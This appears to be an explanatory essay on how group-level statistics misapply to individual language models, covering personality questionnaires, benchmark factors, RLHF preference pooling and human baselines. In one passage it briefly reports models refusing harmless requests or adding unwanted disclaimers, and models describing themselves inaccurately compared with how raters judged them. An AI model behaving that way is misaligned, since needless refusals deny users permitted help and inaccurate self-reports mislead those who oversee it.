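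Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, objected to how Fisher and colleagues framed the problem. Inferences between levels can still work if researchers account for the ways people differ. In the typing example, comparing typists of equal skill gives the correct 0.1 extra errors per word. So does an experiment in which a researcher picks half the typists at random and makes them type ten words per minute faster. Skill will be about equal in both halves, so the faster half will average one more error. Clinical trials support conclusions about the average patient in the same way. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, add that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025)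 therefore goes too far in calling variation between individuals "uninformative" about variation within them.

Language models meet the stationarity requirement more easily than people do, because with fixed weights, prompt and settings, every new conversation draws from the same distribution of answers. But homogeneity fails if any two models have different average answers. A factor found across fifty models may still describe one of them, but to show this, researchers would have to vary that model's prompts or training and check that the same answers change together.

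### Trait or habit of answering

A personality score can misrepresent even how models differ. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure a single trait). Five came from a 300-question Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had also taken. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, using questionnaires and choices between gambles.

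Their test relies on the direction of the questions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed question, such as "I worry about things", counts towards neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed one, such as "I keep my cool", counts against it. A respondent who just favours high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to question $j$ as:

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

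The midpoint of the scale is $m$, the keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward questions and −1 for reverse ones, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The respondent's average is about $\theta_i+b_i$ on forward questions and $2m-\theta_i+b_i$ on reverse ones. On a five-point scale with $m=3$, a worrier with a trait of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward questions and 2 on reverse ones. A respondent with a trait of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both.

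Across respondents, trait differences push the two averages in opposite directions and bias differences push them the same way. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f,\bar R_r)=\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2$$

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias.

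| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | Without models that gave one answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Five models chose the same number for all 300 questions, but removing them doesn't change the sign of any correlation in the table. With many questions, the share of variance due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation in the table. This share is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

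Bias also explains why these tests can look reliable. Researchers often take high correlations between a scale's questions as a sign that the questions measure one thing. Across the 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that this consistency correlated with the share of reverse-keyed questions at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Models' Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all questions were keyed the same way, and fell to around zero when the keying was balanced. The pattern held for all ten ways they presented the questions. One gambling task is harder to interpret because its keying coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a respondent who takes risks only to avoid losses would look biased.

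A general tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, doesn't fit the results, because some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones. Size made little difference to bias among the open models. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was no larger than the typical person's. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average human respondent, and by that comparison even the proprietary models look clearly worse. But people's positive and negative biases cancel when averaged, so the comparison understates how biased individual people are.

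The 81–90% is also a share of the variance between models, not of any one model's score. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, trait variance would be zero and bias would account for 100% of the variance, even though each model would be agreeable. Most models here actually scored near the middle of each trait, but an individual model still needs its own calculation. A model that averages 4.5 on forward questions about agreeableness and 1.7 on reverse ones has an estimated trait of 3 + (4.5 − 1.7)/2, or 4.4, and a bias of only 0.1. The panel's 81% is no reason to discard that estimate, though it would still only describe answers to a questionnaire.

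### A questionnaire made for models

Human questionnaires may work poorly for language models because they ask about parties and worries, which mean little for a model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Factor analysis gave five factors that didn't match the Big Five, with alphas of at least 0.93.

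Contreras then checked these self-descriptions against the models' behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
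| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions correlated only weakly with those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, but most of the correlations Contreras found were well below that. Verbosity came closest at 0.40, although with only 25 models that correlation is compatible with zero.

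The high alphas are weaker evidence than they look. About half of the directly worded items were reverse-keyed, which should help expose bias, but Contreras aligned items by the sign of their estimated loadings instead of their intended direction. A habit of agreeing alone would therefore also have produced a high alpha. Items that asked for a choice in a scenario ranked the models in an unrelated order, with an average correlation of −0.07.

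Writing items for models avoids borrowed vocabulary, but the five factors still come from differences between 25 systems. They don't show that deference or boldness is a single thing inside any one system.

### The general factor across models

Researchers have also run factor analyses on models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier attempts, including one by Ilić and Gignac. They analysed 591 models and found one factor, with an average loading of 0.81, that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They called it "Artificial General Ability", after *g*. With loadings that high, two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.66 (0.81 × 0.81).

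Kearns suspects that such factors mostly reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so benchmark scores will correlate positively across models of very different sizes even if the abilities have nothing else in common. If size accounted for 60% of the variance in both arithmetic and history scores, and nothing else linked the two, they would correlate at 0.6 across all the models and at zero among models of the same size.

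Model size seems to explain part of the correlation between tasks. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of parameter count (the number of adjustable weights). A simple factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, but parameter count explained only 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it explained 25%. Calling the factor a proxy for size is therefore too strong, at least if size means parameter count, though the amount and quality of training could account for some of the rest.

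In a thesis, Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its scores. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns credits this to treating size separately, but the model also transformed the scores, stretching out differences near 0% and 100%. A version with the same transformation but without size gave almost identical shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Whether one general factor dominates therefore seems to depend on the scale used for the scores, which is a reason not to treat the answer as a discovery about machine minds. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

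A general factor is still useful for prediction. If a new model resembles the models in the analysis and did well on several benchmarks, we can reasonably expect it to do well on others. Kearns doubts that there is a stable population to generalise to, because companies may release only models that test well, and the field changes quickly.

The factor is much less useful for predicting what would happen if someone changed one model. Extra training on mathematics might improve the model's history answers, make them worse or have no effect, and correlations across models aren't enough to predict which. The correlations also don't show that the model uses the same mechanism for both subjects. Researchers could find out by training or disabling parts of a single network and measuring which scores change together.

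### A human taxonomy as a definition of general AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a taxonomy of human abilities based largely on factor analyses of people's test scores. The assessment covers ten areas, each weighted 10%, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage.

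The human categories may not describe how models differ. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their benchmarks into the same theory's categories and, Kearns reports, couldn't get an acceptable fit. This is only modest evidence, because nobody designed the benchmarks to measure those categories.

Hendrycks and colleagues can defend their definition without claiming that models share the human factor structure. People are the only clear example of general intelligence we have, so a list of human abilities is a sensible place to look for gaps. Each area has its own tasks, and whether a system can do them depends only on that system. Mathematics and memory don't have to be separate factors across models for this purpose, just as a driving examiner doesn't need to know whether parking and signalling are correlated across drivers. The definition uses the taxonomy as a checklist, which avoids the error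 that Borsboom and colleagues describe.

The total score is harder to defend. In people, abilities correlate positively, so an average over ten areas usually gives a fair idea of each. But a model can be excellent in one area and have no ability in another, and two models that score 57% could have very different gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

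Factor analysis can find only abilities on which people differ, so the checklist may also omit those that nearly every adult has to the same degree, such as keeping track of who is speaking in a room. These abilities produce no correlations, and test designers have no reason to measure them in people, but a machine might lack them. Developers could add such an ability to the list once they notice a system failing at it, but studies of how people differ won't help them find it beforehand.

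## Reward models that pool many annotators

Questionnaires and benchmarks describe an existing model, whereas a reward model helps train a new one. People often say that a language model trained with a reward model "has learned human preferences", which suggests that the annotators had a single set of preferences and that the language model now shares it.

The usual procedure, in which annotators pick the better of two answers, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a score $r$ to every answer using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

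$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then train the language model on these scores, adding a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

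Every comparison comes from a particular person, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available to researchers typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the choice. Fitting one score per answer to such data makes sense if all annotators share one preference and disagree only because they sometimes choose wrongly. Micha (2025) points out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the formula treats comparisons as noisy measurements of a common truth. This is plausible when one answer contains an arithmetic mistake, but less so when annotators disagree about how blunt an answer should be.

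### Different populations, same choices

Suppose 60% of annotators consider answer A better than answer B by 2 units, and the other 40% consider it worse by 4. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, meaning how good each answer is by that person's standards. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks A is:

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.018\approx 0.536$$

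The best-fitting score difference is $\ln(0.536/0.464)$, or about 0.14 in favour of A. But the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B. Very different populations could also produce the same 53.6%.

| Annotators | Chance of choosing A | Average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 4 | 53.6% | −0.4 |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.14 | 53.6% | +0.14 |
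| 53.6% prefer A by 10, 46.4% prefer B by 10 | 53.6% | +0.7 |

Developers can't use anonymous comparisons of A and B to tell these populations apart, however many they collect. John's 70% chance of answering a sum correctly was ambiguous in the same way, because it could describe one person's unreliability or a division between people.

Strong preferences count for little because the formula flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 4 units already chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change their choices. If the 40% preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the average utility difference would fall from −0.4 to −14.8, but the fitted difference would fall only from 0.14 to 0.11. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more general result. If utilities are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution,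 the pooled fit is a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone with no preference, 0.105 for a preference of 2 units and 0.018 for one of 4, so pooling gives the most weight to the people who are least sure.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled training amounts to a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer wins against the others.

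The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. If all pairs appear equally often and each answer can have any score, the scores must satisfy the following equation for every answer $a$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ and a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as half a win:

$$\sum_b \sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)=\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

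Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority need that information badly. Training on the pooled preferences would teach the chatbot to leave it out, even though including it has higher average utility.

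Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, except in some unusual cases, pooling correctly ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails when some answers divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant information does.

Another drawback of Borda counts is that they depend on which other answers the annotators happened to see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers.

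| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, answer 2 gets the highest score. If answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 does. Answers 1 and 2 almost tie when compared with each other, but answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57% of comparisons and answer 2 beats it in only 52%. Showing answer 3 more often therefore raises answer 1's score relative to answer 2's, although nobody's opinion has changed. More data won't fix this, because the frequency of answer 3 depends on how developers sample answers.

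Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens outside invented examples by estimating political groups' utilities for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option in 136. A modest change in sampling was enough for half of these questions. The surveys asked for opinions and intentions, not choices between chatbot answers, so the 20% may not apply to RLHF data.

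### What anonymous comparisons can't identify

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking of answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, if there are at least two answers and two types of user. In the table of three populations, for example, B has the higher average in the first and A has it in the other two, so a method given only the choices must get at least one of them wrong. Shirali and colleagues also prove that standard fitting methods can't consistently estimate how much users disagree about a pair.

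In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost by pooling many people's comparisons. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a given sharpness. At a sharpness of 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which it achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average utility. This is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in ordinary populations.

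*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a machine-learning paper from ICML, similarly argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons aren't enough to determine both how large the subgroups are and what each one prefers. Two simulations support this, each with two subgroups that want opposite things on five attributes. In the first, the conflict was severe, and the pooled model ended up with almost no preference on any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population's choices but 0.06 to 0.07 for each subgroup's. These correspond to typical errors in probability of about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a subgroup. The second simulation gradually increased the difference between the subgroups, and the ratio of subgroup error to population error rose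 from 1.08 to 4.32.

The simulations show that a model can fit a population well and its subgroups badly. They don't establish the stronger claim about identifiability, because a single set of scores can't describe two opposed groups even if the data reveal exactly who belongs to which. The proofs are better evidence for that claim. The paper's practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that researchers who say their method respects diverse preferences should report the make-up of the subgroups, the estimates within each, the size of the identification gap and how far the results depend on the assumed mix.

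### The Sign Estimator

The impossibility results allow preferences to vary in any way. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that preferences vary symmetrically, so that for every person whose utilities are above the average, there is another whose utilities are below it by the same amount. Under this assumption, when annotators compare two answers, the one most of them choose also has the higher average utility.

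Their Sign Estimator therefore ignores how large the majority is. It picks scores that put the chosen answer ahead in as many comparisons as possible, whereas ordinary fitting fits the scores to the 53.6%. Given symmetry and enough data, it ranks answers by average utility. If utilities are also linear in an answer's features and the comparisons cover those features well enough, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most statistical estimates. Finding the best scores exactly is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

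Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted utilities to those estimates and treated the fitted utilities as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated direction of average preference and the true one fell from 63° with ordinary fitting to 41° with the Sign Estimator. The rate at which the estimate and the true average disagreed about which answer was better fell from roughly 13% to under 8%. These personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. According to a summary of the published 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than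 the standard one on real human-feedback datasets.

The Sign Estimator still fails on the 60/40 example. That population isn't symmetric, and A wins 53.6% of comparisons, so the method ranks A first, as ordinary fitting does. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, in which 70% of users mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. With only two options, their method would get that case wrong too.

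### Three readings of a reward score

If a reward model scores A 0.14 above B, someone might conclude that a typical annotator slightly prefers A, that the group should choose A, or that the trained language model prefers A.

The score alone supports none of these, but it does support a prediction that the next anonymous annotator from the same pool will choose A about 53.6% of the time. In the 60/40 population, no annotator slightly prefers A, and Gölz and colleagues say the reward describes a "mythical" user. To support a claim about a typical annotator, researchers need repeated choices from identifiable people.

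Whether the group should choose A depends on why developers consult annotators. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They may be extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, in which case disagreement is noise and the designers can overrule them. They may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide. Coyne argues that this authority requires a random or representative sample of the population, and probably also the designers' consent to be bound by the result. So when a company recruits contractors and checks their work against its own answers, the resulting score is best understood as an estimate of what the company wants. To present it as the public's decision, the company would need a representative sample and a reason for combining the votes the way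 it did.

A claim about the trained model concerns a different system. If training works perfectly, the model produces each answer with a probability proportional to:

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability before this training, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for changing the model. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a score difference of 0.14 multiplies the odds of A over B by about four. A model that used to produce both equally often would now produce A about 80% of the time, although the annotators chose it only 53.6% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would push this closer to 100%, so training can reduce variety in this way. The 80% therefore partly reflects the developers' choice of $\beta$. Researchers have to test the model itself over many prompts to find out whether it favours A in any broader sense. Shirali and colleagues likewise argue that nobody should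 use a trained model to represent its users' collective preferences, even when the aggregation was sound.

### Average utility, majorities and a single model

Developers who release one model for everyone can't avoid pooling annotators' judgments. *Mission Impossible* (2026) argues that no single model can satisfy groups whose moral judgments conflict, except in degenerate cases. A shared model may also be desirable, for example where accuracy or safety matters more than individual taste.

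Shirali and colleagues defend average reward as the target for a pooled reward model. They argue that choices reveal only the differences between a person's utilities, so adding a constant to all of that person's utilities changes nothing observable. A good aggregation rule shouldn't depend on these constants. Suppose two answers have utilities of 0 and 3 for one type of user, and 2 and 1 for another. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off type would pick the second answer, whose lowest utility is 1. Adding 10 to both of the first type's utilities makes the same rule pick the first answer, whose lowest utility is now 2. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural default.

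Reward models that pool annotators often come close to the annotators' average reward. Shirali and colleagues relabelled real chatbot conversations with the choices of three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO.

However, averaging annotators' utilities makes sense only if one person's unit of utility is comparable to another's, and in the Bradley–Terry model the unit reflects how consistently a person chooses. An annotator who reads carefully and always picks the clearer answer will appear to care more than a distracted annotator with the same values. Shirali and colleagues also accept that the choice of aggregation rule is a social question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

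Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, object that developers should choose a voting rule for its properties instead of adopting one by accident. Micha shows that when scores must be a linear function of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can fail to rank one answer above another even if every annotator prefers the first. It can also depart from the majority on some pairs even when some set of linear scores would match the majority on every pair. A version of the Copeland voting method avoids both failures.

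*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can fail to select an answer that beats every other answer head-to-head. Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two. But a Borda count ranks answers by their share of the votes across all their head-to-head contests, so B comes first with 70% to A's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. In this example, the three who prefer A could make it win by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's share to 40% and raise C's to only 50%.

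It isn't obvious that A should win in the 60/40 example, since B is nobody's last choice. The two main complaints about pooling also conflict. Those who favour average utility think it gives too little weight to minorities with strong preferences, while those who favour majority rule think it can override the majority. In this example, the majority wants A but B has the higher average utility, so no rule could satisfy both groups.

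Gölz and colleagues find some overlap between winning votes and raising average utility in Nash learning from human feedback. This method looks for a mix of answers that would, on average, at least tie with any other mix in head-to-head votes, and it also has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can be exponentially worse once developers add a penalty for changing the model.

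### Keeping annotators apart

Knowing that even two comparisons came from the same person helps distinguish the three populations above. An annotator who compares A and B twice, without remembering the first choice, picks A both times with a probability of 46.6% in the first population, 28.7% in the second, and 53.6% in the third. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree, then use that estimate to correct DPO approximately.

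An exact correction is possible with much more information. Suppose a panel of five people represents the 60/40 population, with three who prefer A by 2 units and two who prefer B by 4. The odds of all five choosing A rather than all five choosing B are $e^{3\times 2-2\times 4}$, or $e^{-2}$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by five gives −0.4, exactly the average difference in utility. But only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any consistent method of this direct kind must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In their test with the three simulated types, training on unanimous choices raised the reward model's agreement with the average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They got those choices by resampling until the types agreed, which real annotators wouldn't tolerate. They also suggest a more practical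 method, which is to fit a separate reward model to each type and average the scores.

Two other proposals record more about each choice instead of identifying annotators. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove that, if rewards are linear in known features, the mix of preferences can't be identified when each person chooses once between two answers, but can be when each chooses once among three. Suppose half of the annotators like long answers and half dislike them equally strongly. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50, as if nobody cared about length. If each step from short to medium to long raises the reward by 2 units for one group and lowers it by 2 for the other, a three-way choice would give 44% short, 12% medium and 44% long, whereas people who didn't care would choose each a third of the time.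 *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Under its model of decision-making, adding these times is enough to recover the population's average preference from anonymous data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional reward models, which give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested the models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the hidden context was the instruction annotators were given rather than differences between the annotators themselves. By one version's estimate, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 23% for the harmlessness data alone and 47% for the two combined.

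They also measured how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of prompts. Another distributional version did so for 32% when they used its average score, but only 13% when they scored answers by the bottom of their range. So knowing that an answer is divisive helps only if developers decide how to use that information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that two-way comparisons aren't enough to determine a common type of distributional model, which gives each answer a mean and a variance. For instance, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices the same. The paper proposes fixing this with two extra reference points, or anchors.

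Another approach sorts annotators into clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each cluster, trains one language model per cluster with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. It then combines the models into one that minimises the largest loss to any cluster. The method requires several comparisons from each annotator. When Aouad and colleagues tried a similar algorithm on their simulated people, two clusters improved on ordinary pooling, but three and five clusters did worse than two.

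*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree, using 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. It reports better classification than with majority votes or separate models of each annotator. But it scores the results against majority-vote labels, which is an odd way to test whether the method preserved minority perspectives.

A cluster is still a group, so assigning its average preference to one member can be another ecological fallacy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that a person's preferences change with context.

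Personalised rewards aim to avoid this by estimating each user's own preferences. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a hidden variable to represent what is distinctive about each user. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a set of shared preference directions from an anonymous crowd, which can help align a system with an individual. *Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) argues that the field should move towards personalisation because the "average user" may not exist. Personalisation measures preferences at the right level for a claim about one person, but it needs data on each user, and Halpern and colleagues worry that taking it too far would create echo chambers.

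Their alternative is an ensemble of reward models that needs no annotator identities. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first matches the share of annotators who do. If 53.6% of annotators prefer answer A, reward models with 53.6% of the weight should prefer it too. A perfect match is computationally hard to find, but a small ensemble can come close. For example, the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators would have an expected squared error of at most 0.25/25, or 0.01, so the typical gap would be 10 percentage points or less. Developers could show users the range of answers, let them pick a reward model, or draw a reward model at random for each request.

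Halpern and colleagues state that the ensemble doesn't recover the annotators' real preferences, because infinitely many mixtures would fit the same data. One of its reward models might prefer both long answers and blunt ones even if no annotator prefers both. The ensemble can therefore support a claim about how much a population disagrees over each pair of answers, but its individual reward models don't represent individual people.

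### Annotations without a stable preference

All these remedies assume that annotators have preferences to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others form one on the spot. The second population in the table, in which everyone prefers A by 0.14, could equally consist of people with no view who, slightly more than half the time, pick whichever answer comes first.

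Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one annotator rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, which asks how harmful a prompt is, 36% did, although some of those prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two similarly dangerous requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0.

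They then classified 44 inconsistencies in PRISM that involved exactly the same prompt and answer. They judged that 25 reflected no real attitude, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, 4 a problem with the task and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't imply that most annotations reflect no real attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many annotators have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

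In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because selecting for consistency may partly select for extreme ratings. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt 100, for example, is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

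Their argument is a particular problem for personalisation. Pooling many people's arbitrary answers averages out some of the noise, but a personal reward model fitted to a few answers from one user may fit the noise as if it reflected that user's values. Clustering has a similar problem, because people whose arbitrary answers happen to agree can look like a group. Developers could check for this by repeating some comparisons before they personalise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical model for such repeated comparisons, which separates the difficulty of an item from stable differences between annotators and from one annotator's variation between occasions. It also provides a test of whether a task behaves as though it has one correct answer for everyone or different answers for different people.

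Having annotators repeat their ratings can't detect every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a failure of measurement invariance, since the same question measures different things in different people. The remedy in that case is to rewrite the instructions, because a personalised model would represent a difference in vocabulary as a difference in values.

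## Average-human baselines

Developers and journalists often say that a model beats the average human on some test. The human baseline in that comparison usually summarises several people's results, and evaluators calculate it in different ways. The mean score is the share of all answers that were right. The median person is the one in the middle when people are ranked by score. A majority vote counts a question as solved if most people solved it, while a more generous rule counts it if even one person on a panel did. Some evaluators average only over the people who succeeded, usually to find out how long a task takes.

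Suppose ten people take a test of twenty questions and each misses a different two. Nine of the ten get any given question right.

| Human figure | Value | A model that scores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 90% | wins |
| Median person | 90% | wins |
| Best person | 90% | wins |
| Majority vote | 100% | loses |
| At least one person right | 100% | loses |

The model scores higher than every person who took the test but lower than the same people answering as a panel. If all ten people had missed the same two questions, every human score in the table would be 90%, and the model would beat them all. The mean is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure whether people's mistakes overlap, much as Robinson's state percentages didn't determine how many residents were both Black and illiterate.

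The mean and the median can also differ. If five people score 95, 95, 90, 90 and 30, their mean is 80, so a model that scores 85 is above the mean but worse than four of the five.

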